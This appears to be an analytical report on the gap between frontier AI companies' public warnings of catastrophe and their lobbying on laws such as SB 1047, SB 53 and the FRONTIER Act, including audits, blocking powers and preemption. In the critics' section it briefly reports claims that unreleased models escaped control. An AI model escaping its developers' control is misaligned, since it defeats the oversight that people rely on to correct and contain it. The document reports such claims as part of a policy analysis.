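# Why AI companies that warn of catastrophe oppose binding rules: the rival explanations

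## What AI companies say about risk and what rules could do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, the heads of several of them have publicly warned that AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control. Several of the same companies have lobbied against laws that target those dangers. The belief-policy gap is the mismatch between the danger a company describes and the rules it supports or opposes.

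In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that was close to passing. It would have made developers of the largest models publish safety protocols and protected employees who told the state about serious dangers. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, lists attacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons among the harms the bill was meant to prevent. In OpenAI's letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon supported the goal of safe development but argued that weapons risks were a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers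 and companies out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly too strong, since Kwon did object to giving enforcement to state bodies. But Kwon's complaint was about which government should regulate and the bill's effect on the state's economy. He did not argue that any of the safety duties was wrong in itself.

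Two years later OpenAI's position had changed considerably, which is why any claim about what a company wants needs a date. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Days later, OpenAI supported a federal audit mandate for the first time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

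### The companies and the 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released the statement that Altman signed. IT Brew (2023) reported more than 350 signers. The table draws on the list of names in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

| Company | What it does | Signers of the 2023 statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Makes ChatGPT and the GPT models | Sam Altman (chief executive), Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and others |
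| Anthropic | Makes the Claude models; former OpenAI staff started it in 2021 | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Google | Makes the Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (head of DeepMind), Shane Legg, James Manyika and others |
| Microsoft | Early backer of OpenAI; also trains its own models | Kevin Scott (chief technology officer), Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer) |
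| Meta | Owns Facebook; made its name in AI with freely downloadable models | Yann LeCun, then its AI research lead, did not sign |
| xAI | Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX; makes the Grok models | Co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu |

The statement is a one-sentence call to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It names no law and no body that should act. The Center for AI Safety kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice a concern that many found hard to raise. As a result, signing it commits nobody to any particular policy, and an executive can sign it and oppose every bill on offer without contradicting it. Still, governments do not rely on the goodwill of the people who handle nuclear material or dangerous pathogens, so readers may take the comparison to imply binding rules of some kind.

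### From promises to limits on pace

Policies differ mainly in how much they leave AI companies to decide. Suppose a company tests a new model before release. Volunteers with a little biology training use the model to plan how to produce a dangerous virus, and they get much further than a second group with only a search engine, so the model fails the company's own standard.

If only voluntary commitments apply, a company decides for itself what to do when its model fails a test. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the most prominent recent example. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called it "morally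 binding". A company that kept this promise would show the failed test to its auditor and its board, but if it then released the model anyway, the accord would give a court no grounds to punish it. Two weeks before the signing, a group of advocacy organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this objection to voluntary commitments in general, writing in a letter to the Senate that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

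A binding rule is a legal duty with penalties, court orders or liability behind it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, is a convenient specimen because it combines several types of rule. Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the details. The mildest part is a transparency rule, which makes a developer publish or report its safety practices without dictating them. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In the imaginary case the company would have to report the danger to a new official in the Commerce Department, even if it used the model only internally. If it deployed the model, it would also have to publish a risk assessment, though it could black out passages for public safety. It could still go ahead with the release unless its own framework forbade that, in which case it would risk a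 fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The rule thus turns a promise into a duty and leaves most of the promise's content to the company. (Not all of it: the official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so the bill goes somewhat beyond pure transparency.)

The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor has to check. A compliance audit checks whether the company did what its framework says. The FRONTIER Act would require one every year from large developers. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also face a harder test. A licensed outside body with access to unredacted records would judge whether the safeguards make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That body would see the failed virus test, and if it judged the danger imminent, it would have to refer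 the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It could not stop the release itself. Spending $10 billion over three years works out to about $9 million a day, so even the smallest company in this class, if it were in a close race, might decide to pay a penalty of $1 million a day, roughly a ninth of what it spends on AI development.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. If the company released the model and someone used it in an attack, victims could sue, and the failed test would be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger. The fear of such a lawsuit may be enough to prevent the release. But this deterrent is limited, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a pandemic could cost far more than that. Legislators can also use liability law to protect developers. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) describes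 an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm for companies that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under that bill, the case would depend on whether releasing a model after a failed weapons test counts as reckless. A rival Illinois bill would create liability for certain harms to children (Fortune, 2026).

A blocking power lets the government stop or reverse a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the deployment, internal use or further development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and doing so willfully would be a crime. Under a licensing system, by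 contrast, a company needs permission before it releases anything, so the failed test alone would keep the model off the market until the company showed that it had fixed the problem. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted a blocking power, together with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Help with a biological weapon is one of these kinds, but only if the help is "not otherwise publicly available". The bill text on Representative Trahan's website (2026) excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A company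 could therefore defend itself by showing that a search engine is just as useful, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot is.

The strongest instrument is a limit on the pace of development. The earlier instruments deal mostly with the model that failed, but a pace limit would also restrict its successor. The company might have to stop training anything more capable until it could reliably prevent this kind of failure. In September 2026, Lehane asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not specify what would trigger them. A pace limit can be unilateral, binding one company or place, or universal, binding all competitors. A company may accept a universal limit but refuse a unilateral one.

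### Preemption

In the United States, both Congress and the states can regulate AI developers, but a federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. In the imaginary case, suppose federal law requires only a report on the failed test, while a state wants to forbid the release. The state can forbid it if the federal requirement is a floor, but if it is a ceiling, the company may release the model as soon as it has filed its report.

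A bill can therefore both strengthen and weaken regulation. The FRONTIER Act would create the federal duties described above and bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. It would leave alone state laws that protect minors or apply to all businesses. Preemption can also be temporary. An earlier House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company that asks for "federal rules" may want stricter rules, weaker rules or one set of rules, and only the text of a bill shows which. These were all still proposals in mid-September 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

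### Lobbying, trade associations and campaign money

Companies influence such bills through several channels. One is lobbying, in which a company's own staff or outside firms contact officials directly to shape a law or a decision. Federal law requires lobbyists to file regular disclosures. In *Generative Influence*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched these filings for mentions of AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles and found that 3,570 people had lobbied on such issues in 2025, about 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55 and Amazon 48. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has throttled federal regulation, but their numbers support only the weaker claim that companies are heavily present. Most of these lobbyists also work on other subjects, and a filing that mentions AI may concern energy supply or government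 contracts. Filings also don't have to state which side the client took.

A trade association lobbies for its members as a group. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI issues, the most in the same count. The day after OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, the Chamber asked Newsom to veto the bill, and *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) described the requirements as premature. A member company can stay silent about a bill, or even sound sympathetic to it, while its association opposes it. But membership does not prove that a company agrees with everything its association does. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which deals mainly with infrastructure.

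Companies, their executives and their investors can try to change who holds office by giving money to political committees that advertise for or against candidates. The ads are often about subjects unrelated to the donors' interests, so it can be hard to link the spending to a particular AI bill.

### Three gaps that critics often merge

Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), both former OpenAI employees, wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Such charges often conflate three separate gaps.

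One possible gap is between what executives believe and what they say in public, where they may exaggerate the danger or play it down. Outsiders cannot observe belief, so the evidence has to come from leaked documents, former staff, or actions too expensive to take without believing the warning. Commercial benefit does not show that a warning is insincere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay worked partly as marketing for Anthropic but said this did not make Amodei insincere.

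A company can also sincerely believe its warning and still propose policies too weak for the danger. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI pointed to federal bills it had endorsed, which would have given the government's AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that nothing in the federal efforts would stop a company from releasing a foreseeably catastrophic product. Readers can measure this second gap by comparing a company's public warning with its public proposal and asking what the proposal would do about a case like the failed virus test.

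The third gap is between what a company publicly proposes and what it lobbies for. A company might call for mandatory audits on its website while its lobbyists ask legislators to narrow the audit clause. The evidence comes from letters, testimony and requested amendments, but much of what lobbyists say in meetings never becomes public. Some cases that appear to show this gap do not. In 2025 OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. If its lobbyists then pressed legislators for exactly that, there would be no third gap, however large the second might be.

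Whether executives believe their own warnings changes what a given piece of evidence can prove. An executive who privately thinks the danger is small and lobbies against safety laws is acting consistently with that belief, but the public warning is dishonest. If the executive is truly afraid, the warning is sincere and the lobbying seems to conflict with it.

### The explanations on offer

An explanation also has to fit the change over time. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, the safety law that Newsom had signed a year earlier, so a theory that covers only opposition covers only part of the record. The main candidates are these:

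- Warnings are cheap talk, which costs the speaker nothing and may help to sell the product.
- A company that accepts limits alone loses ground to its rivals, so it wants only rules that bind everyone.
- Executives take the danger seriously but think that the particular bills would do little about it, or would do too much damage elsewhere.
- Nobody yet knows enough to write good rules, so binding ones should wait.
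- Investors have put in so much money that companies resist whatever might delay the return.
- Companies adjust their positions to whoever governs and to what voters currently want.
- People who gain from building the technology convince themselves that the world is safer if they are the ones who build it.
- The staff who write the warnings and the staff who deal with legislators are different people with different goals.

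## How large the gap between warnings and lobbying is

Since 2022 the six companies have had to take positions on much the same laws, so their records can be compared. SB 1047 is the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53, its milder successor, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar disclosure duties. Federal preemption of state AI laws has come up repeatedly. In 2025 supporters of President Trump's budget bill tried to use the bill to override those laws. The Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of general-purpose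 models, who can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The FRONTIER Act is the House bill that combines audits with a blocking power. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Most entries up to mid-2025 are based on a lobbying scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, and most later ones are based on the companies' own publications. A dash means that a company's position is unknown, not that it is neutral.

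| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Wanted amendments; then wrote that benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | — | Registered "concerns"; lobbied against | Elon Musk supported |
| SB 53 (2025) | Supported before passage | Opposed in 2025; asked for additions in August 2026 | — | — | Called it a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it | — |
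| RAISE Act (2025) | Policy head criticised it in 2025; in 2026 the company said it had supported recent state transparency laws | In September 2026, listed it among laws it had supported | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | — |
| Federal preemption | Opposed in 2025; in June 2026, only for an equally strong federal law | Supported in 2025; in 2026, wanted states to align until Congress acts | Supported in 2025 | Lobbyists acting for it supported in 2025 | Supported in 2025 | — |
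| EU AI Act (2022–23) | — | Lobbied to weaken | Lobbied to weaken | Lobbied to weaken | Lobbied to weaken | — |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | — | Backed the audit mandate in September | — | — | — | — |

Only two of these entries show a company or its chief backing a state safety bill before its outcome was decided. Musk backed SB 1047, though he wrote only that California should "probably" pass it, and Anthropic backed SB 53. Preemption divides the companies most clearly, since in 2025 Anthropic opposed it and OpenAI, Google and Meta supported it.

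### Where the scorecards are open to dispute

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scorecard covers seven developers, two of them Chinese. It groups the evidence under the EU AI Act, state bills and preemption, and gives a short summary for each company, based on press reports, open letters and submissions to governments.

Some of these summaries are questionable. Two trade groups that represent both Google and Meta, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote against the RAISE Act. The Future of Life Institute says Meta opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups", but for Google it mentions only groups "with ties to" the company. Meta co-founded Tech:NYC, which may justify part of the difference, but readers who compare the two entries will probably think Meta did more than the evidence shows.

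The institute's entry on OpenAI and SB 1047 says the company argued that third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation, but OpenAI's letter of August 2024 did not object to those requirements. The scorecard also omits Microsoft and SB 53. The institute could hardly have included SB 53, because OpenAI and Anthropic took their positions on that bill in the following two months.

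*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, pairs statements under the heading "What They Say" with actions under "What They Do". One entry pairs Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying on the enforcement of safety standards in California. Another contrasts Anthropic's call for governments to create testing and auditing regimes with its lobbying against the testing and auditing that California proposed.

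These pairs are striking, but they show Anthropic's position only at one moment in the summer of 2024. They omit the amendments that followed and Amodei's later letter to Newsom, in which he cautiously favoured the bill. The list also mixes lobbying with other complaints. Of the four distinct entries on OpenAI, only the one on the EU's AI rules concerns a law. The others concern the company's plans to become a for-profit business and changes in how Altman talks about danger. Altman's changed forecasts may deserve criticism, but they are not contradictions between a warning and a policy.

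### Lobbying money

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia in the same quarter at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

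In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying, nearly three times its earlier level, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, almost double what it had spent before, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter, a record, and that Anthropic overtook Nvidia. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts $20 million in first-quarter lobbying by eleven technology companies and their trade associations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's additional spending on elections at over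 $180 million before the 2026 midterms.

These totals show that the companies care more about Washington than they used to, but they don't measure opposition to regulation, because they combine lobbying for and against it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But Anthropic lobbied in 2025 against the plan to preempt state laws. It also spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, when it asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models. Finding out what the companies want from Washington requires reading their letters and proposals.

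### The critics' case

Critics can grant that some companies have supported some laws, because their main complaint is that the companies prefer rules that leave decisions to the companies. In its September 2026 letter to the Senate, ARI asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set enforceable safety standards, and to preserve the states' right to go further. The signers, who included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. If they are right, neither legislators nor the public can check whether a developer keeps its own commitments, and a law that mainly enforces those commitments achieves little.

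OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) illustrates the critics' point. It proposes federal legislation that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, and require it to evaluate frontier models before release. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would therefore be a weak check if it were understaffed.

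On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

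This accusation is more about what Anthropic builds than what it lobbies for, so it would stand even if Anthropic supported every bill in the table. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. A safety researcher may have signed because Anthropic does not act on its warnings, and an accelerationist because the warnings seem overblown. Still, the statement points to a possibility that a table of legislative positions does not show, that a company can call for limits on AI development while building AI as fast as it likes.

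### What the companies now propose

Anthropic has a fairly good answer to the charge about lobbying. It backed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, and it opposed preemption while its main rivals supported it. In June 2026 it went well beyond transparency with its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for a legal power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines that depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply only to very large models from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. But Anthropic also suggested that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch approach". In an essay from the same month, Amodei also wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

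The fullest version of Anthropic's position so far is from 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

1. Risk assessment. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
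2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block commercial releases as well as internal training and use, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
3. Embedded evaluators. Outside experts would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
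4. A speed limit on self-improvement. The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to develop its successors.
5. Pacing. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The testing principle would let the government make the final decision in a case like the failed virus test. The two principles on speed are much vaguer. Amodei called the whole list "an early outline", and a pacing law could mean almost anything until someone specifies the pace. He also rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", so readers who think the danger calls for a halt will still see a large gap.

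Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps. It now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research that would make future models more capable, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. These steps go beyond promises, since both delay its own work. But Stanton also quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that warning applies equally to Anthropic's own waiting period.

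OpenAI's proposals have moved in the same direction, though not as far. In September 2026 Lehane asked Congress for common testing requirements, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and a duty to monitor models for misalignment (the pursuit of goals that violate human intent). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" to the list. This seems to be a misreading, because the gate in Lehane's text is a safeguard that OpenAI set up for its own Astra model before wider use inside the company. He did not ask Congress to impose it on anyone. He asked for shared standards on when to slow down, but not for a government power to block releases. The FRONTIER Act contains such a power, but OpenAI endorsed only parts of that bill, according to CBS News.

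An equivalent is harder to name for Google and Microsoft. Google's clearest legislative request came in 2025, when it asked for preemption together with a light federal framework. In July 2026 Hassabis published a paper that Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised as a contribution to the debate on international standards. But legislators cannot tell from a paper by the head of Google's laboratory whether the company supports a particular bill. Microsoft's clearest act was signing the European code of practice, which shows that it accepts a set of safety procedures in Europe but not that it wants a similar law in the United States.

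### What large companies disclose about AI risks

Companies can acknowledge danger in their annual reports as well as in speeches and open letters. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. The sample consisted of the top 100 companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model classified the passages, and human reviewers checked every result.

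An estimated 62 percent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk (95 percent confidence interval, 54 to 70 percent). Among the top 100, the share was 32 percent. Most of these companies only use AI, so these figures are weak evidence about frontier developers. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. Hardly any company in the whole sample mentioned dangerous capabilities or the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which a panel of 272 experts had ranked among the most severe risks.

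This suggests another mismatch, between what executives sign and what their companies put in official documents. Senior figures at Google and Microsoft signed the 2023 statement on extinction, yet most developers in the sample did not mention the risk of misaligned AI. But the review cannot show whether this mismatch exists at the companies that warn most. Saeri and colleagues sampled only listed companies, so several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are missing. A company may also manage a risk without disclosing it. The 15 percent figure is a group average, so it does not show whether Google, Microsoft or Meta was among the few that acknowledged misalignment.

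### What distorts the measurement

A company that supports a bill late looks more supportive than it was. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53". By then it had, but OpenAI had argued against the bill while it was before the legislature. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) compared a patchwork of state rules to regulations that might have lost America the Space Race. Lehane's post also endorsed four more California bills, all of which the legislature had already passed. According to Stanciuc, Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Lehane openly explained that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities, and that may well be sincere. But an endorsement can hardly help a bill that is already law, so a scorecard should record both what position a company took and when.

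Anthropic benefits from the same effect. In its June 2026 proposal, it claims to support the recent state transparency laws, but its policy head, Jack Clark, criticised the RAISE Act in 2025.

Counting bills is also misleading if some of them are weak or regulate somebody else. Lehane describes OpenAI's four California bills as follows. One regulates AI auditors, one creates a process for designating independent assessors, and one makes companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards. The fourth puts duties on chatbot companies, but its purpose is to protect children. All four may be good laws, and all would be included in a count of "safety bills supported", but as he describes them, none makes a frontier developer do anything about catastrophic risk.

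SB 53 raises a similar difficulty, since it is only a transparency rule. Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", in an essay looking back on what safety advocates, among whom he counted Anthropic, had asked for until then. Anthropic's support for SB 53 therefore shows that in 2025 it lobbied for what it publicly proposed, but not that the proposal was in proportion to the danger.

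Trade associations and private lobbying mostly distort the picture in the companies' favour. Because trade associations led the fight against the RAISE Act, that row of the table says little about Google and Microsoft themselves. Private lobbying tends to come to light only when journalists or campaigners obtain documents, as happened with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft look bad on that law partly because people investigated them. The dashes for Anthropic and xAI may mean that they did not lobby against it, or that nobody found out. (For xAI there is a simpler explanation, since Musk founded it only in 2023, when most of this lobbying was already over.)

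### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

The gap was widest at OpenAI and Google between 2023 and 2025. Leaders of both companies signed the statement on extinction, but the companies lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act, opposed SB 1047 and supported preempting state laws before any strong federal law existed to replace them. Microsoft's record on the EU AI Act and preemption is similar, but there is less evidence. Meta resisted the same rules and also refused to sign the European code. Its gap is smaller than its opposition suggests, because Yann LeCun, its research lead at the time, did not sign the statement. There was no visible gap at xAI over SB 1047, and the company's later record is too thin to judge.

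The mismatch at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 was mainly that the company warned of mass destruction but asked for transparency as the remedy. Since June 2026, this gap has been narrow, at least on paper, for testing and blocking powers. The gap on pacing will remain uncertain until Anthropic backs a bill that specifies a pace. OpenAI has closed most of its gap on transparency since 2025 and much of its gap on audits since September 2026. Its gap on blocking power remains wide, because it describes risks that call for "extreme caution" but has not asked for a law that would let the government stop a release.

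## Warnings as cheap talk or sales strategy

Perhaps the warnings mean very little, and executives issue them because doing so has some benefit and no downside. The lobbying against binding rules would then need no further explanation.

### The cheap talk model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the true state of affairs and a receiver who does not. The sender sends a message, which may be vague, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message does not itself leave the sender worse off or commit the sender to anything. The receiver cannot check the message, but interprets it in light of what the sender wants.

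Suppose a company knows how dangerous its models are on a scale from 0 to 1, while the legislature considers every value equally likely. The legislature wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, so it would choose a strictness of 0.70 for a danger of 0.70. The company wants rules 0.05 less strict. If the legislature believed every number it was given, the company would report 0.65 when the truth was 0.70. The legislature would anticipate this and stop trusting exact numbers.

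The company can credibly send only a few vague messages. In the most informative outcome, it calls the danger "modest" up to about 0.53, "serious" from there to about 0.87, and "extreme" above that. The legislature responds to each message by setting strictness at the middle of that message's range, which is about 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93. At a danger of 0.53, the company would like a strictness of 0.48, which is halfway between the responses to "modest" and "serious", so it gains nothing by sending the milder message.

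The further the company's interests diverge from the legislature's, the fewer distinct messages it can credibly send. If the company wanted rules laxer by 0.25 or more, the legislature would learn nothing from what it said. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that, at the extremes, full honesty is possible between parties who want the same thing, and talk conveys no information between parties whose gains are each other's losses.

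The direction of the bias also matters. In this example "extreme" is the most precise of the three messages, because a company that wants lax rules has no reason to exaggerate the danger, so legislators should find its warnings fairly believable. A critic who dismisses the warnings as cheap talk therefore has to name an audience whose alarm would benefit the company. Critics have offered four versions of the charge.

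| Version | Who has to believe the warning | What the company gains | What it should want from legislators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | Customers and investors | A reputation for powerful products | Nothing that delays sales |
| Distraction | Legislators and journalists | Less attention to present harms | Rules about remote dangers only |
| Capture | Legislators | Rules that burden smaller rivals | Strict rules |
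| Goodwill | The public, officials and staff | Credit for being responsible | Voluntary commitments |

### How much a costly act proves

A costly signal is an action expensive enough that a company without the stated belief would be unlikely to take it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how such signals could help policymakers judge intentions in AI. A company may bear the cost immediately, by delaying a product, or year after year, by turning away customers. It can also make a promise that would be expensive to break.

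Acts that require sacrifice are stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than warnings are, as some invented numbers help show. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, where "sincere" means that its leaders believe what they say about the danger. Suppose also that 90 percent of sincere companies would issue a public warning, and that 60 percent of insincere ones would too, because warnings take little effort and may be useful. Sincere companies are then 1.5 times as likely to issue a warning, so a warning raises the probability that a company is sincere from 50 to 60 percent.

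Suppose the company now does something costly that 50 percent of sincere companies would do, but only 10 percent of insincere ones. That multiplies the odds that it is sincere by five, to 7.5:1, or about 88 percent. If the company had the same opportunity and didn't take it, the odds would fall to 0.83:1 and the probability to 45 percent, slightly below where it started.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10 percent of insincere companies would perform the act. If the act also brings commercial benefits, so that 30 percent of them would do it, the probability rises only to 71 percent. An observer also cannot multiply the odds by five again for each further sacrifice, because a company that wants a reputation for caution has the same motive for all of them. The fifth sacrifice therefore adds much less evidence than the first.

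### Advertising

According to the advertising explanation, warnings help sell AI because a product dangerous enough to threaten humanity must also be good enough to buy. Evidence that this works is hard to find. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) considered whether talk of existential risk had increased hype and investment, and found no evidence that it had. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the paper judged ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the point about causation seems right. Smaller effects are still possible, since a warning that impressed a few large customers would not show up in industry-wide totals.

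Most industries with dangerous products try to reassure people. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, points out that the nuclear industry always minimised the risk or the scale of reactor accidents. He treats this contrast as a sign of how novel the AI companies' approach is, but it could equally suggest that danger is usually bad for business. AI may be an exception, because the same skill can make a model both dangerous and useful. For example, a model that can break into computer systems is also valuable to people who defend them.

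### Distraction

Kayser-Bril's main charge is that companies talk about future catastrophes to draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. On this account, AI companies gain by changing the subject the same delay that tobacco companies gained by answering unwelcome findings with calls for more research. The European Commission's 2021 documents on AI risk did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of that year's statement on extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules in the United States. Within months she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

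The order of events fits the charge, but the companies may instead have got what they wanted through direct lobbying. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all lobbied to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it than that they plotted it.

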